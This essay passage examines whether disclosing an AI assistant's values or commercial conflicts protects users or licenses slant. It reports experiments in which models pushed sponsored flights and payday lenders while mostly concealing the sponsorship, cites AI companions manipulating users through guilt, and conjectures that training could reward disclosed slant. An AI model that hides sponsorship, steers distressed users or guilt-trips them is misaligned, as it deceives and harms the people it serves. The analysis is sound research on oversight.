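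Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment on politeness by Pak and colleagues, in which people took a difficult quiz with a chatbot that mixed correct answers with invented ones. The experiment measured how well people told the two apart and how ready they were to accept an answer. It bears on whether politeness makes an answer more convincing, not on whether people who already distrust an answer feel awkward rejecting it.

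Pressure seems most likely with AI companions. Smith and colleagues cite research in which AI systems manipulated users with guilt and appeals for sympathy. In Zhou and colleagues' health experiment, people consistently preferred AI to a search engine for only one of five uses, emotional companionship, whether or not they had read the cards about risk. A lonely user who asks her companion how much to give to charity, and hears that it cares deeply about strangers, may not want to disappoint it.

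The charity experiment could test this with two additions. It could disclose the weighting either in a note on the page or as the assistant's own statement of what it cares about, and it could have participants choose their share either in the chat window or on a separate page after closing the chat. If participants gave more in the chat window than on the separate page after reading the assistant's statement, but not after reading the note, that would be evidence of pressure.

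## What disclosure might do to models and their developers

In the coin-jar experiment, the student who inflated the suggestion also earned the bonus and had to disclose it. With an AI assistant, these roles can belong to different parties. Suppose a donation website builds an assistant on a developer's model and keeps 3 percent of every gift. If a user with a $50,000 income gives 8 percent of it, the website earns $120, and if she gives 2 percent, it earns $30. The website writes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, but the developer's training largely determines how much weight the model gives to strangers. The model writes the answer the user sees and earns nothing from her gift.

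If the website then adds a notice that its assistant may lean towards giving, the staff who write the system prompt are in much the same position as the students, because they have a commission and a conscience and have warned her. The developer's staff have no share in the gift, but they may have other stakes. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue from them within six weeks.

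### Models that disclose

Moral licensing in a model would require that training had made it reluctant to push a biased answer and that this reluctance weakened once the user had been warned, but it would not require feelings. Strategic exaggeration would require more, because the model would have to try to influence the figure the user finally gives, expect her to discount its own figure, and raise that figure to compensate. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested did not do this, even when instructed to maximise their own payoff.

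A model might also pick up the human pattern without either motive, though this is conjecture. People often write "I may be biased, but" just before a strong recommendation, and the surgeons who admitted a bias also argued harder for surgery. A model that learned from such text could give a stronger opinion after a disclaimer because the two tend to occur together.

Maier and colleagues tested what models do when a business gives them a reason to be biased and leaves disclosure up to them. Repeating an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, they had twelve models act as a travel assistant whose system prompt mentioned a sponsorship agreement with three airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one for $500 to $700. In a second experiment, the user asked to book the cheaper flight. In a third, the system prompt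 told the model to promote payday lenders, and the user was in financial distress.

| | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the sponsored flight | 47% | 53% |
| Brought up the sponsored flight when the user had asked for the other | 42% | 45% |
| In those cases, did not clearly disclose the sponsorship | 72% | 69% |
| Promoted a payday lender | 96% | 100% |
| Recommended the sponsored flight when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table | 1% | 0% |

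The models varied widely, recommending the sponsored flight between 17 and 81 percent of the time. The concealment rates are less certain than they look, because some models rarely brought up the sponsored flight in their 100 trials per experiment, so their rates depend on as few as 8 replies. A second AI model judged whether each reply disclosed the sponsorship. In an early version of the analysis, it put concealment at only 3 percent because it counted the phrase "Sponsoring Partners", which the models repeated from the system prompt in their hidden reasoning, as disclosure to the user.

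The experiments therefore measured how often models disclosed, but not how disclosing affected their advice. Salvi and colleagues came closer with their "Sponsored" labels, but the page showed the labels, so the models had no duty to disclose anything. Neither team gave a model the same stake with and without a duty to disclose, as Cain and his colleagues did with students.

The donation website would suit that test. Researchers would give a model the same user and the same facts each time, with one of five system prompts:

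- no fee;
- a fee, with no mention of disclosure;
- a fee that the model must disclose before it recommends a share;
- a fee that the model must disclose after it recommends a share;
- a fee that the page discloses, as the model knows.

Models write their answers in order, so a disclosure that follows the figure can affect the figure only if the model has planned ahead. If the recommended share rose only when the disclosure came first, the model would probably be copying a habit of human writing. If the share also rose when the page made the disclosure, either licensing or exaggeration could explain the rise. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling the model either that users usually subtract 2 points after such a notice or that users ignore it. Exaggeration would raise the figure only in the first case, while licensing would raise it in both.

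This would be much cheaper than an experiment on users. If a model's recommendations had a standard deviation of 2 points, 200 answers under each system prompt would usually be enough to detect a difference of about half a point. The same design would test value choices if the fee were replaced with an instruction to weigh strangers' interests heavily, and the fee disclosure with a value disclaimer.

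### Training that forgives a disclaimer

Disclaimers could also affect a model through its training. Developers commonly train models on scores that people, or other models, give to their answers. Suppose a reviewer gives 6 out of 10 to an answer that explains both sides of the charity question. An answer with a firm figure is more useful and would get 7, but the reviewer takes off 2 points if it leans one way. It then gets 5, and training favours the balanced answer. If a disclaimer leads the reviewer to take off only half a point, the slanted answer gets 6.5 and training favours it instead.

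Over many rounds of training, the model would learn to slant its answers and disclose the slant. It would not need to expect any discounting, and the reviewer would be the one treating disclosure as a license for the slant. This is a conjecture, and the scores are invented, but a developer could easily test the idea by having reviewers score the same slanted answers with and without a disclaimer. A smaller penalty would sometimes be justified, because a disclaimer improves the answer if it states the weight used and the share that a different weight would give. A sentence saying that the answer "reflects certain values" does not improve it, and a reviewer who forgave the slant because of that sentence would be rewarding boilerplate.

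### What developers publish

Two of the best-known developer value statements are the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 and OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since. Both are long and contain real value choices.

Under Anthropic's constitution, when someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and "generally err on the side of their autonomy". A user planning a risky solo climb could work out the direction of Claude's leaning, which is to help her where a cautious friend might try to talk her out of it. She could not work out its size, because "generally" doesn't tell her how dangerous the climb would have to be before Claude gave her welfare more weight. The constitution is less useful for the charity question. It lists many things for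 Claude to care about, from individual wellbeing to the protection of vulnerable groups, but "in no particular order", and it does not specify how much a stranger counts compared with a daughter.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a principle headed "Assume an objective point of view". By default, the assistant should describe the main views on a contested question fairly and avoid taking sides. This is a value choice too, since someone has to decide which views are significant enough to include. But disclosing it doesn't help the user decide which way to correct an answer, because the company aims for answers that lean neither way. If the assistant answers "8 percent", she could suspect that it has departed from the Spec, but she couldn't tell whether 8 is too high or too low for her.

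More detail would not entirely solve the problem, because these documents describe what a company wants its model to do, which may not match what the model does. A developer could write that its assistant gives a stranger's good a tenth of the weight it gives the good of the user's family, train the model on that sentence, and still get one that behaves as if the figure were a fifth. A financial advisor's firm, by contrast, knows exactly what his commission is.

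### Disclosure as a condition of sale

Since July 2025, US federal policy has allowed companies to sell the government language models that reflect certain value choices if they disclose those choices. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking covers factual accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. Under ideological neutrality, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

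A separate provision required the budget office to let vendors meet the second principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A company with a published statement like the Model Spec would already have one of the listed documents. The order does not extend this option to the first principle, so a vendor cannot excuse false answers by disclosing them. The order covers only government purchases.

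The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued its guidance in December 2025. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated the exception for judgments that users can readily access but did not define "readily accessible". At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for:

- its acceptable use policy;
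- a summary document about the model, the system or the data, such as a model card;
- resources that help users work with the model;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for system prompts, especially instructions for questions that are "subject to individual interpretation", and for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Most of this material goes to the agency's purchasing staff. An employee who asks the agency's assistant a question may never see any of it, even though the judgments must be accessible to her as the end user. A value disclaimer in the answer itself would clearly meet that standard, but it is much less clear that a long document on the developer's website would.

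### From disclosure to testing

In 2026, agencies began to write contract terms that relied less on disclosure. In March, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would bar contractors from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments, with no exception for judgments that users could see. Contractors would have to give the government documents on known biases if it asked. The draft counted commercial and political considerations, advertising and endorsements as biases, so it treated conflicts of interest and value choices as one problem. The government could also run its own tests for bias without revealing its methods.

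In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) applied the budget office's guidance to the department's own contracts. The letter's definitions repeat the exception for accessible judgments, but the attached contract clause makes an exception only when a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Contractors must also test for bias, using, where feasible, pairs of prompts that differ only in their political side, and give the department a summary of the results if it asks.

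In June, GSA published a revised draft for comment, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the ban now covers judgments that enter through the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) or system prompts. It would apply to a business like the donation website if that business worked for the government. The three lawyers mention no exception for disclosed judgments, but they quote only part of the draft's sentence on the ban.

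The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a firm that merely uses or integrates someone else's model cannot generally guarantee that the model is neutral. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group for smaller technology companies, argued that the clause would put virtually all models in violation, because every developer has to choose its training data and does so intentionally.

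Both groups represent companies that would bear the costs. The trade group also reads the text too broadly, since choosing data intentionally is not the same as intentionally building in an ideology. But its main point is sound, because a developer can disclose how its assistant weighs strangers against family but cannot remove the weighting. If officials counted such a weighting as an ideological judgment, a strict ban would push companies to build assistants that avoid the question or to falsely claim neutrality.

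### The case that disclosure licenses slant

Under the executive order, a vendor whose model has a deliberate slant can comply by removing the slant or by making it accessible to users. Publishing a paragraph is usually easier than retraining a model or rewriting instructions that the company likes, so many vendors would presumably keep the slant and publish the paragraph. Staff might then argue less about the next slanted instruction, because the company has already told everyone that it has a point of view. As in the coin-jar experiment, users who don't read the disclosure, or who read it and discount too little, would be worse off than if the company had felt some discomfort about the slant.

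In the book experiment, participants chose sponsored books more often when the promotion was open and labelled (55 percent) than when the chatbots had instructions to hide it (41 percent). A chatbot that has disclosed its purpose can praise a book more lavishly than one that has to hide it. Requiring the hidden promoters to disclose might therefore have led participants to choose more sponsored books, even though it would have helped them notice the promotion. Because the researchers wrote both sets of instructions, the result shows that openness leaves more room for persuasion, but not that a company would use it.

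No experiment on companies tests the rest of the argument, but researchers could look for the effects it predicts. Developers revise their value statements, and older models sometimes remain available after newer ones are released. A researcher could ask an older and a newer model the same questions about a value the company has newly disclosed and about others it has not. If the newer model had moved further towards the company's view on the disclosed value than on the others, that would be some evidence of licensing. It would not be conclusive, since the company might have published the value because it had already decided to train the model harder on it.

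### The case that publication restrains companies

Published value statements could put pressure on AI companies, as hygiene grades did on restaurant owners, even if most users never read them. The pressure could come from journalists, researchers, competitors and customers large enough to employ experts, who could hold a company to a standard it chose for itself. If a critic finds that an assistant favours large donations, a published statement may let her show that the company broke its word, and not only that she disagrees with the assistant.

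Models are also easier to check than doctors, since researchers can question them as often as they like. Two studies from 2025 did this with published specifications. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, in *SpecEval*, turned developers' documents into more than 100 statements about behaviour, generated prompts to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge the answers. They covered 16 models from six developers and found that compliance differed by up to 20 percent between providers. This method may miss faults that a company's models share, but it makes a failure hard for the company to dismiss, because its own model identified it.

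In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated situations in which a model had to favour one legitimate value over another, and gave them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' answers diverged sharply. Such divergence was a good predictor of problems in the specifications, including principles that contradicted each other or allowed several readings. This supports the idea that publishing a specification lets outsiders find faults, including faults in its text. Neither study shows that a company changed its model in response, which is how disclosure made restaurants cleaner.

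Publication may also deter a company before anyone runs a test. Many advisors refused a conflict of interest that they would have had to disclose, and a developer might likewise avoid a weighting that it would not want to defend in print. For example, a company would probably not want to publish a rule that its assistant should recommend larger gifts on websites that share their fees with the company, so having to publish its rules gives it a reason not to adopt that one. Publication does not deter a company from adopting values it is proud of, which may well include a general concern for strangers.

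Both arguments depend on how specific the statement is. Suppose a company writes that its assistant "cares about people everywhere". Recommending 2 percent and recommending 15 percent would both be consistent with that, so a researcher could never show that the company had broken its word, and its staff could cite the sentence to defend almost any answer. If the company instead writes that the assistant gives a stranger's good about a tenth of the weight it gives the good of the user's family, the assistant should recommend 8 percent on the proposed experiment's invented figures, and a researcher who kept getting 12 would have found a breach.

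Federal purchasing rules could push companies towards the vaguer version. A vendor that violates the neutrality principle and does not fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay the cost of taking the system out of use. The Association for Competitive Technology complained that under the June draft, vendors would not learn how the government tested their models until it was already moving to end a contract, and that the tests could change with each administration. The government has a reason to keep the tests secret, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. But a vendor that does not know which judgments officials will count as ideological takes a risk with every precise value it publishes. A phrase like "cares about people everywhere" gives officials much less to object to.
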